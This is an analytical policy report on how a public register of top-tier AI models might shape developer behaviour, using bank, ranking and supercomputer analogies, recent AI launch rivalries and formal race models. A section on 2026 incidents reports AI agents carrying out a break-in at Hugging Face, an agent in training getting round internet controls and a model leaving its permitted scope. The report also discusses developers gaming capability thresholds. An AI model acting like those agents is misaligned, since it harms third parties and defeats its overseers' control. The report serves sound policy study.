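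For AI, the result suggests that staying out of the top tier could hurt a company more than getting in would help. If a register covered every leading developer, investors would assume that a model missing from it was second-rate, and the company might rush to avoid that. If the register was patchy, as the European training-data summaries are, a missing name would resemble the "no rank" condition, which did little harm. A more complete register would be more useful to the public but would put more pressure on companies that were not on it.

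Doing Business also shows how a score can diverge from what it is meant to measure. It recorded laws as written, and surveys found that firms in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones. In 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, suggested that staff had manipulated the ranking against Chile's socialist government, then retracted the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, thought a conspiracy unlikely but did not find the numbers credible. The Bank ended the report in 2021, after an outside law firm found that staff had altered data in favour of China and Saudi Arabia. A treaty body that named top-tier states would face similar lobbying, possibly from its largest funders.

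The ranking differs from an AI tier because countries were competing for a good mark on something they openly wanted, and a high place brought no duties. The evidence shows that officials and investors respond to public comparison, but it can't show how they would respond to a warning that also imposed burdens.

### Banks that shrink in December

The list of global systemically important banks comes much closer. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has issued it yearly since 2011. It names the banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. Supervisors score large banks on size, cross-border business, links to other institutions, complexity and how hard their services would be to replace. Banks above a cut-off go into one of five buckets and must hold extra capital, from 1% of their risk-weighted assets in the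 lowest bucket to 3.5% in the highest. Regulators initially left the highest bucket empty to discourage banks from growing into it.

Being on this list also carries some prestige, since customers may take it as a sign that governments would not let the bank fail. A 2015 study of bank share prices by Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt found that the new rules as a whole reduced the value of the banks they covered, but that the official designation had a positive effect that partly offset the loss. Investors seem to have valued the designation despite disliking the duties that came with it.

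The banks responded mainly to the duties. Much of the score depends on year-end figures, so a bank can reduce its surcharge by cutting certain business in December and rebuilding it in January, a practice called window dressing. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, a study of European data by Behn and colleagues, found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end. The cuts were larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. In a 2020 note for the US Federal Reserve, Berry, Khan and Rezende found that American banks on the list lowered their surcharges mostly by reducing their holdings of privately negotiated derivatives in the fourth quarter.

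Window dressing makes the published tiers less informative, because a bank that can shrink quickly looks safer than one that can't, even if they pose the same danger for the rest of the year. It can also disrupt the markets that the banks withdraw from in December.

Some American financial companies outside banking went further when regulators gave them a similar label. GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, sold most of its business, and regulators removed its designation in June 2016. Regulators might hope for this response, since the company became less dangerous to the financial system. The insurer MetLife fought the label in court, and in January 2016 it announced that it would separate much of its US retail business, citing the burden of the designation. A judge overturned the designation that March, but MetLife still spun the business off in 2017 as Brighthouse Financial.

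AI developers could stay just below a threshold more easily than banks can. A bank has to unwind contracts, whereas a developer could schedule an official test before the last stage of training, or submit a weaker version and keep the stronger one for its own staff. It could also stop a training run slightly short of a compute limit and make up the difference with later improvements. European rules already rely on the developer's own estimate of training compute. Testing throughout the year would make some of this harder, but regulators would still need to know which models exist.

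### Supercomputers: from boasting to silence

Being on the Top500 list imposes no duties. Since 1993, a small group of computer scientists has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations, a test called Linpack. Owners choose whether to submit a machine. Some have doubted that the test measures anything useful, and the American operators of Blue Waters, a very large scientific supercomputer, declined to enter it in 2012 for that reason.

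Governments treated the list as a contest between nations. China took first place in November 2010 with Tianhe-1A, and two months later President Obama cited the world's fastest computer in his State of the Union address as a sign that other countries were catching up. China led again from 2013 to 2017 with two other machines. When the American machine Summit took first place in 2018, the US Department of Energy celebrated it as a national achievement. By 2019 China had more than 200 of the 500 entries.

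Being on the list later became riskier. In 2015 the US government had restricted sales of American technology to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, saying it believed their machines had supported nuclear weapons work. It added more institutions in 2019 and 2021. A high Top500 rank showed American officials which centres had the most advanced equipment, though the restrictions were not a penalty for appearing on the list.

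China first reacted by competing harder. In 2016 it submitted Sunway TaihuLight, which took first place with processors designed in China and showed that the country could lead without American chips. The Institute for Advanced Study essay anticipates something like this when it warns, in discussing North Korea and Iran, that outside pressure can make a weapons programme more prestigious to the government that defies it.

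After the later restrictions, Chinese centres largely stopped entering their leading machines. In 2021, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a major award in supercomputing, for work on a new Sunway machine that did not appear on the list. Outside experts thought China had at least two systems in the fastest class by then. China's entries had fallen below 100 by 2024, as older machines dropped off and few new ones replaced them. Jack Dongarra, a founder of the list, has linked the withdrawal to American restrictions. The timing fits his explanation, but China was also tightening control over technical data generally, so sanctions may not be the whole explanation.

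The centres' scientists still published papers and competed for prizes, which earned them credit among colleagues without giving foreign governments an official rank to act on. Meanwhile, the public list kept showing an American lead that might not have been real. An AI register that left out Chinese models could mislead readers in the same way.

### When a label attracts

Together, the cases suggest that the response depends on whether the benefits of being listed outweigh the burdens. The benefits are investment, recruits, votes and diplomatic standing, while the burdens include extra capital requirements, inspections, delay and sanctions. A developer or state that stands to gain overall will welcome the label and may exaggerate to get it, but one that stands to lose will try to avoid it.

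Avoidance can mean stopping or shrinking the dangerous activity, or it can mean hiding it. Suppose that hiding costs K, and that a developer which hides a model expects to be caught with probability p and then pay a penalty F. Hiding pays when:

B − V > K + pF

A bank that shrinks its balance sheet in December faces a small K and usually breaks no rule, so even a modest surcharge makes window dressing worthwhile. A Chinese supercomputing centre faced no penalty for staying off a voluntary list, and it had little reason to submit once the restrictions had raised B. Raising the burden of a top tier without improving inspection would therefore increase concealment and reduce prestige.

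The condition for building a top-tier model at all is different. A developer that expects revenue or other advantage R from the model and a training cost C will build it if R + V is greater than C + B. For the largest laboratories, R is probably so big that the label seldom changes the decision. The label could change it for a company or government with a weaker commercial case, much as prestige may have done for France. It could also affect timing, if being first to enter the tier was worth more than being third.

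| Category | Value of the label | Burden | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon state | High in the 1960s, lower for later entrants | Sanctions and isolation for states outside the legal class | France built weapons, Ukraine gave them up, India tested without the title |
| Doing Business rank | Investment and political credit | None for being listed | Governments chased higher ranks |
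| Systemically important bank | Some reassurance to investors | Extra capital, rising by tier | Banks lowered their scores at year-end |
| Top500 | National and scientific credit | None at first, later possible exposure to sanctions | Chinese centres competed, then largely withdrew |

V and B are linked, which complicates the design of a tier. Strict duties can add to a label's prestige by convincing people that the category is serious. They may also protect established companies if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The balance between V and B also changes over time, as it did for nuclear weapons between de Gaulle's France and independent Ukraine. Four cases chosen from different fields can't prove the rule, and it is partly true by definition, since V and B are hard to measure except through what people do. The rule still helps predict which entries on an AI register would be inflated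 and which would be missing.

### Governments that want an AI rank

Several governments have already said how high they want to rank in AI. China's State Council, in its 2017 plan for AI, set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has promised to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. At present each government can choose the measure that suits it, such as patents, investment, chips or test scores. A treaty register that named states would provide an official measure, and leaders could set targets for it as they did for Doing Business.

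Governments would find such a target attractive partly because they would share in the status when a national company entered the top tier, while the company carried most of the burden of testing, security and delay. South Korea, for example, could celebrate its first top-tier model without running any inspections itself. Governments might then subsidise companies to reach the tier, or press the regulator to admit a doubtful case. States would have more reason to hesitate if the treaty also gave them duties, such as hosting inspectors or limiting the number of top-tier training runs in the country.

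It is less clear whether China would want its companies listed in the top tier. A listing would be a national success, but Washington could also use it to choose which company to restrict next. The United States had already put Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, on its trade blacklist in January 2025. If Chinese developers expected more such restrictions, they might follow the supercomputing centres and keep their strongest models unlisted, at least while they depended on foreign chips. American companies would face no comparable threat from their own government and could use a listing as advertising.

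### Is danger good marketing?

Critics say that AI companies already promote their models by calling them dangerous. When OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model in February 2019, it withheld the full version because people might use it to produce misleading text in bulk. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse, and defended the gradual release as an experiment in responsible publication. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, so the warning looks excessive in hindsight, though OpenAI could not have known how people would use the model.

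In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a related charge, accusing Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would hurt smaller competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California law the company had supported exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a fairly good answer to the claim about smaller competitors, but it doesn't settle whether talk of danger also helps to sell Anthropic's products, which is closer to what Virkkunen, the European technology chief, suggested about the industry.

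Developers can also point to the burdens that come with their labels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards against theft and weapons-related misuse. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for them, only that it could no longer rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution by treating its ChatGPT agent as High in biological capability without direct evidence that the system could give a novice serious help. A company that only wanted attention could have issued the warning without adding security and blocking requests, which cost money and irritate customers.

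Those costs make the accusation of marketing less convincing but do not refute it. A company can sincerely fear its own model and also know that the fear impresses investors. It also chooses the label and most of the duties attached to it, so it can keep the burden below the benefit. If the duties it set itself proved too expensive, it could rewrite them, which a bank can't do with its capital surcharge.

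A treaty would take that choice away from developers if an outside body decided the tier and the duties. A company that wanted to exaggerate its model's abilities would then have to accept inspections and limits it had not designed. Bank supervisors mostly worry about institutions that make themselves look smaller than they are, but an AI regulator would still have to watch for both developers who hide a strong model and developers who present an ordinary one as dangerous.

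## Does publishing capability results make rivals speed up?

AI companies react to each other's launches, but in the best-documented cases they brought a release forward by a few weeks at most or moved staff between projects. It is much harder to say whether they would react the same way to an official label, because no government is known to have placed a named model in a top tier while rival companies were still trying to match it.

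Companies usually learn about a competitor's new model from a product release, benchmark results (scores on standard tests), or both. They can lose customers to the product, and the benchmark scores show how far behind they are. A register would add only an official tier label, which would mean that a regulator or treaty body had judged the model dangerous enough for extra duties. Rivals would learn little from the label about a model already on sale, but much more about an unreleased one.

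### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in a long chain of steps before answering, and it did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several published tests. DeepSeek also charged little for it and let anyone download its weights. Rivals therefore got a product, its test scores and a working copy to study at the same time.

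A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive and wrote, as The Hill reported, "we will pull up some releases". OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, the date on the system card from OpenAI (2025). Earlier reports suggest that R1 did not speed up this release. Quartz had reported in December 2024 that OpenAI planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, Altman thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested the model and said it would ship in about two weeks, according to Windows Central (2025). OpenAI had already settled on a final version by then, so R1 can hardly have cut the outside testing short.

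OpenAI may also have brought forward deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. *Reasoning in High Gear* notes that it launched a few days after o3-mini. Outsiders can't tell whether R1 changed that date without OpenAI's earlier internal schedule. In the rest of his post, reproduced in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025), Altman said the company was mostly excited to continue with its existing research plans and that computing power mattered more than ever. An executive whose competitor has just drawn wide attention has reason to promise faster releases whether or not he changes any dates.

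The clearer change was in policy. By 1 February Altman was saying OpenAI needed a new open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), and by April the company was planning an open model. OpenAI had previously said it withheld such models partly because Chinese firms might exploit its technology. An outside expert quoted by Fortune (2025) did not think the plan was mainly a reaction to DeepSeek, and thought OpenAI would otherwise lose influence among people who build on open models. Still, DeepSeek's release seems at least to have weakened a precaution, which is closer to what critics of a register fear than an earlier launch would be.

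The same expert said that the "DeepSeek moment" had shown Chinese start-ups were no longer behind, but that many people in the field already knew this. President Trump nevertheless called DeepSeek a wake-up call for the American industry. A register could have a similar effect on politicians, who don't follow benchmark scores, even if rival laboratories learned nothing new from it.

### Gemini 3 and the "code red", late 2025

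Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and put it into its search engine the same day. On 1 December Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, attributes Google's momentum both to the model's capability, with strong results in mathematics, coding and work with images, and to customer growth, with 650 million monthly users in October.

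OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* cites a report by The Verge that OpenAI first planned the release for later in December and moved it up because of competition. If so, the release came at most twenty days early. Some employees reportedly asked for more time, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

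OpenAI denied that Gemini 3 was the reason for the timing. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but that the model had been in development for many months. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that business customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the code red. Both accounts can be true, since a company can spend months building a model and then choose the launch date in a hurry.

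The memo also slowed other work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman wanted staff to delay advertising and autonomous agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that teams were also to pause both the Sora video app and work towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks). Some of what OpenAI put aside was therefore more ambitious, and possibly more dangerous, than a better chatbot. Competition made OpenAI hurry to improve the product its customers were comparing with Google's, but it may have slowed research on more capable systems for a few weeks.

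OpenAI also had good commercial reasons for alarm. ChatGPT's traffic was reportedly falling, and the company hoped to raise another $100 billion while still spending more than it earned. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* reports that OpenAI had already begun a milder "code orange" in October, before Gemini 3 came out. According to Fortune (2025), the delayed projects included several that the company was counting on for revenue, so it was giving up income to defend its main product.

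Altman said that December that Gemini 3 had mattered less than OpenAI had feared, and that he expected to leave the code red by January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025). In *Sam Altman says OpenAI has gone 'code red' multiple times*, he describes code reds as a habit that OpenAI would probably repeat once or twice a year. A company with that habit might declare another over a rival's entry in a register, although six or eight weeks of work on a chatbot is much less than a permanent change of pace.

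Three years earlier the roles were reversed, and ChatGPT's launch set off a code red at Google. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT is built on, so they hardly needed a rival to show them that such a system was possible. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the company would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway, and that its own version still had many problems at the time. Google learned from ChatGPT's launch that the public wanted a chatbot, which it could not have learned from a tier label.

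### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic separated revealing a capability from releasing a product more than DeepSeek or Google had. In April 2026 it gave selected partners, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Other developers learned that Anthropic had reached this level, but most of their customers couldn't switch to the new model. The announcement was a little like a register entry for an unreleased model, although it came from the developer and some partners had access.

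The announcement drew governments' interest, but that interest did not obviously make anyone faster. Besides the European talks with Anthropic mentioned earlier, American officials later asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of partners. This request delayed general access to a competing model, though The Information reported that Altman told his staff a staged release was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible.

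But the request also followed a tense dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 was itself a powerful model, so officials could have wanted a staged release even if nobody had heard of Mythos. OpenAI may also have agreed in order to avoid a similar dispute.

The evidence on whether rivals trained faster is weaker still. By May, OpenAI had its own specialised model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Training and testing such a model takes time, so a gap of about a month fits parallel development at least as well as a response to Anthropic. Showing that Mythos changed OpenAI's plans would require evidence such as a release date brought forward, a budget that grew after April or a planned test that was dropped.

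### The pauses of August and September 2026

That summer, several developers slowed down after serious security incidents. Around the same time, OpenAI warned about Astra, its most capable model, and then designated it Critical in cybersecurity. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

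| Date in 2026 | Incident or disclosure | Change in training or release |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 July | Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out | OpenAI moved to contain the agents |
| 7 August | OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical | It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls |
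| 18 August | OpenAI announced a pause it had made after the break-in | It had stopped some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic reported on its own security measures | It had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks |
| 1–3 September | OpenAI designated Astra Critical | It began releasing Astra to selected customers |
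| 20–25 September | An agent in training got round OpenAI's internet controls | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |

The formal designation can't have caused the August pauses, because it came after them. OpenAI also began releasing Astra two days after designating it. The warning of 7 August is a more likely cause, since OpenAI paused some work the same day. But the company had seen the test results before it told anyone else, and those results would have been a reason to tighten controls even if it had kept them secret.

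OpenAI itself attributed the September pause to an incident. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), gives the agent's escape on 20 September as the trigger. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. On either account, OpenAI paused training because its systems had done something it could not control. The company also had legal and political reasons to be careful, because a US senator had opened an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in earlier that month.

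Publicity may still have helped. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its agents were the likely cause, so the announcement may have prompted OpenAI to look. In late August METR, a non-profit evaluator, published an investigation of how about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages during the test and about 700 had joined the attack. Rival companies could learn far more from this about how a similar failure might happen to them than from a register entry with Astra's name and tier.

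Public calls for restraint came next. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues for pacing, or holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's speed of progress, and cooperating internationally. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, posted that Amodei was right. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

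The companies firmly promised much less than their language suggested. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither company committed to slowing down by a stated amount. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced its new Gemini model on 30 September, with restricted access at first. OpenAI did give up something of commercial value, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal, when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed to stay reliably within its permitted scope in internal tests.

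On balance, the incidents and OpenAI's internal test results explain the pauses better than the public label does. Disclosure probably had more effect on the statements about pacing, since leaders find it easier to call for restraint when everyone knows something has gone wrong. One company's public promise also led another to make a matching one, which would have been harder to achieve with a confidential commitment.

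### What a leaderboard does to a contest

News episodes can't show what would have happened without the news. That requires comparing two similar competitions, only one of which lets players see each other's results. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) makes this comparison for Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Kaggle normally shows a live leaderboard with every entry's score.

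Their first method used records from 57 contests, which averaged about $30,000 in prizes and nearly 900 teams. From the timing and scores of the entries, they estimated how much effort each new attempt took and how much scores varied. They then calculated how the same players would have behaved if each had seen only their own scores. In the model, players made about 21% more entries on average with a leaderboard than without one, and the best score was 1.7% higher. Stronger players made most of the extra entries.

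A leaderboard can lead players to keep working or to give up. Someone with a good score may stop early if she doesn't know that a rival has a better one, and seeing the rival's score gives her a reason to continue. Someone far behind may see that she has little chance and give up. In about a fifth of the contests, the model predicted a lower best score with the leaderboard than without it. The leaderboard raised participation most where each entry was expensive compared with the prize and where the stronger players' scores varied widely, so that the lead changed often.

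The estimated effect came mostly from players seeing the scores themselves, and much less from their expecting rivals to play differently because the rivals could see the scores too. If AI laboratories behaved the same way, hiding the register from the public would do little to slow a developer whose government shared the entries with it.

The second method was an experiment. Lemus and Marshall recruited 220 students, divided them at random into 44 contests of five, and showed a live leaderboard in half the contests. Every contest ran for ten days, with the same type of problem and a $50 gift card as the prize. The reported results work out to about 39 entries per contest with a leaderboard and 8 without. The best score was 0.057 higher with a leaderboard, or about 30% of the average best score. Participation hardly differed (3.5 students per contest against 3.2), so the leaderboard mainly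 changed how hard students worked.

This is good evidence that live scores make people compete harder on average. The AI industry is similar in some respects, since frontier training runs are expensive and the lead changes often, as when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released leading models within a month in late 2025. If a register worked like a leaderboard, the strongest laboratories would probably respond with more effort and some weaker ones might drop out. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* found a similar split in 755 software contests with random assignment, where adding rivals lowered most contestants' performance but improved that of the most skilled. That study changed the number of competitors but not what they could see, so it supports only the point about who responds.

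However, the Kaggle comparison overstates what a register would add. Half of the students couldn't see their rivals' scores until the end, whereas AI companies can already read public rankings and try each other's products. A tier would also give them less information than a leaderboard. Extra entries in a prediction contest harm nobody, and the students had no safety work to skip, so the study can't show whether the added effort would have come at the expense of safety.

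### What people do when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 more points that round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on, for an average of nine. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and the two split the prize if they tied.

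A player who won or tied could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing the winnings. A setback affected only the winner's own earnings, so the game left out the harm that a dangerous AI system could do to everybody else.

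The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players did not choose Safe significantly more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The findings in the paper's title came from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest statistical model, a player who was level in the race and had last chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had last chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

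The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had last chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this link was only just statistically significant in one version of the model (a 4.8% probability of a link this strong arising by chance) and not significant in another (11.3%). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates link being further ahead with more Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything both players did earlier.

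Every player could see the opponent's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position, so the study can't show whether people would have behaved more safely if that information had been hidden. Players responded most consistently to a rival's carelessness, but a register of top-tier names would show only that a rival is capable. The weaker result on race position suggests that a register could add some danger if it showed clearly who was behind. If it also published evidence that the leaders were taking care, it might encourage others to do the same, because players whose opponent had chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Safe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency among the measures that future experiments should test.

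### The comparison nobody has made

Taken together, this evidence makes some speeding up plausible, mainly among developers already close to the front. The effect should be small for models on sale and larger for unreleased ones. None of it shows how an official label would affect safety. The leaderboard study varied what players could see but gave them no way to be careless, while the race experiment let them be careless but showed them all the same information. (Mathematical models of AI races do vary what rivals know, under assumptions that the next section examines.)

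A small extension of the race game could fill part of the gap. Researchers could randomly assign pairs of players to groups that see nothing about the opponent, see only whether the opponent has crossed a threshold, or see the opponent's exact position. Another group could see the opponent's safety choices but not the position. If the threshold group chose Unsafe more often than the group that saw nothing, a tier label would be adding race pressure by itself. If the threshold group behaved like the group that saw exact positions, publishing only a tier would offer little protection compared with publishing full scores.

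The planned European list offers a test outside the laboratory. When the European Commission first names models with systemic risk, many of them will have been on sale for months with their benchmark scores already public, so the label will be the only new information. Researchers could check whether unlisted developers moved release dates, shortened outside testing or enlarged their next training runs in the following months, and compare those changes with the months before. Regulators would have to collect planned release dates and testing times in confidence before publishing any names. Otherwise, a launch that was already scheduled, as o3-mini's was, could look like a response to the list.

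## What do formal models say about letting rivals see who is ahead?

Mathematical models of technology races can include both what rivals know and how careful they choose to be, which the experiments studied separately. The formulas in the best-known model, from 2013, give mixed results on whether information makes a race more dangerous, although the model is usually cited for finding that it does. Later models suggest that the effect depends on how much a small lead is worth, and on whether rivals learn that a developer has reached a new level or that it has stopped. In the simplest version of the race, a list of tiers is more dangerous than either full disclosure or none.

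All of these models are solved by finding an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium shows what players have an incentive to do if they understand the game and pursue their own interests. Real companies may misjudge the game or care about other things.

### A race that the highest score wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for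 enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Two teams with e = 1 each have a capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the first case, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both then choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d, and since a win is worth s, it gains s × d. But the half of races it would have won anyway become slightly less safe, so it loses d/2. The gain and loss balance at s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%.

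In the next case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. If the rival always sets its safety at half its capability, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1/2, so a team with capability c and safety s wins with probability 2(c − s). The team's expected payoff is 2s(c − s), which is highest at s = c/2, so the same rule is best for both teams. The more capable team then always wins. Its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk rises to 67%.

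If both capabilities are public, the weaker team can drop all precautions and score its full capability. The leader has to match that score to win, so it can keep only as much safety as its lead. The gap between two random capabilities averages 1/3, so the average risk is again 67%.

Information therefore raises the risk from 50% to 67% in this example, entirely because teams learn their own strength. Seeing the rival's strength as well adds nothing on average. With e = 1, the race is mathematically equivalent to an auction in which each team bids its score and the winner keeps the difference between its strength and its score as safety. By a standard result in auction theory, the winner's average profit is the same whether or not teams can see each other's strength. Armstrong and colleagues defend the no-information case by noting that AI researchers know their resources but not how hard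 the problem is. A laboratory that has run its own tests is closer to the private-information case, so the relevant change for a register is from private to public information.

That step can go either way, as their formulas show when the settings change.

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability from 0 to 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
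| Capability from 0 to 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability from 0 to 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Publicity makes the race safer than private knowledge does when enmity is lower. A laggard that can see it is well behind would rather let a careful leader win than take risks to overtake it, so the leader has little need to cut safety precautions. But when capabilities vary more widely, publicity makes the race more dangerous. A strong team that knows only its own capability takes few risks because it will probably win anyway, but it starts cutting precautions if it can see a close rival. Armstrong and colleagues point out the low-enmity exception, although in their abstract they write only that information increases the danger.

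Adding teams raises the risk in the first and last columns. With five teams at the baseline settings, the risk is 80% if no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and 83% in the other two cases.

### Telling rivals only the tier

A register would show whether each developer's capability is above a threshold, without publishing the exact level. Armstrong and colleagues did not study this case, but their assumptions are enough to work it out. In this version of the baseline race, each team still knows its own capability, and a register names every team with a capability above 1/2.

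| Where the two teams are | How often | Risk with no register | Risk if the tiers are public | Risk if exact capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both above the line | 25% | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| One above, one below | 50% | 63% | 66% | 50% |
| Both below the line | 25% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Average | | 67% | 75% | 67% |

If two teams are both above the line, they each learn from the register that their opponent isn't weak. Each then chooses a safety level of s = (c − 1/2)/2 instead of c/2, where c is its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.8 cuts its safety from 0.40 to 0.15. A higher line has a stronger effect because two teams above it must be closer in capability. With the line at 0.9, two teams above it would run a 97% risk of disaster instead of 52%, although with capabilities drawn at random, both would be above it in only one race in a hundred.

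If only one team is above the line, exact figures would help a great deal, since they would show the leader how many precautions it could take without losing the race. From a tier, the leader learns only that its rival is weaker, so it has to guard against one just below the line. The laggard knows its opponent is stronger and takes almost no precautions. It wins about one race in eight, and nearly all of those wins end in disaster.

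Disclosing only the tier therefore does all the harm of full disclosure when rivals are close and has none of its benefit when they are far apart. This is the strongest theoretical argument against a bare list of names, but it assumes full enmity and a race that the higher score always wins. It also assumes that rivals would otherwise know nothing about each other, so it applies mainly to unreleased models.

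### When a small lead decides little

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up but drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. If state A scores k and state B scores j, A wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k − j)))

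where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives the front-runner a 52% chance at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one from 2013.

In this model, states compete less when published capabilities show that they are far apart, because the laggard gains little by cutting corners and the leader has no need to, but states that discover they are close cut safety to get in front. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). In the main numerical example, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

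This happens because the two kinds of race respond differently when luck matters more. Two states that know they are level take fewer precautions to gain a tiny advantage, so when that advantage is worth less, both quickly restore their precautions. States that can't see each other respond more slowly, because most of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind, and they still suspect this when luck matters more.

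Making capabilities public need not add much risk, even in a very decisive race. If the higher score always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% at these same settings, whether information is private or public. In both models, states are safest when they don't know even their own capability, but no treaty could arrange that for developers that test their models.

It therefore matters whether AI is a decisive race, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The lead has changed hands repeatedly, sometimes within weeks, which suggests that a small lead is worth little in the chatbot market. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and developers understand how effort turns into progress. Both conditions fit the scaling up of current AI systems fairly well. Decisiveness would rise further if a leading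 model could speed up research on its successor, because a lead of a few weeks might then grow.

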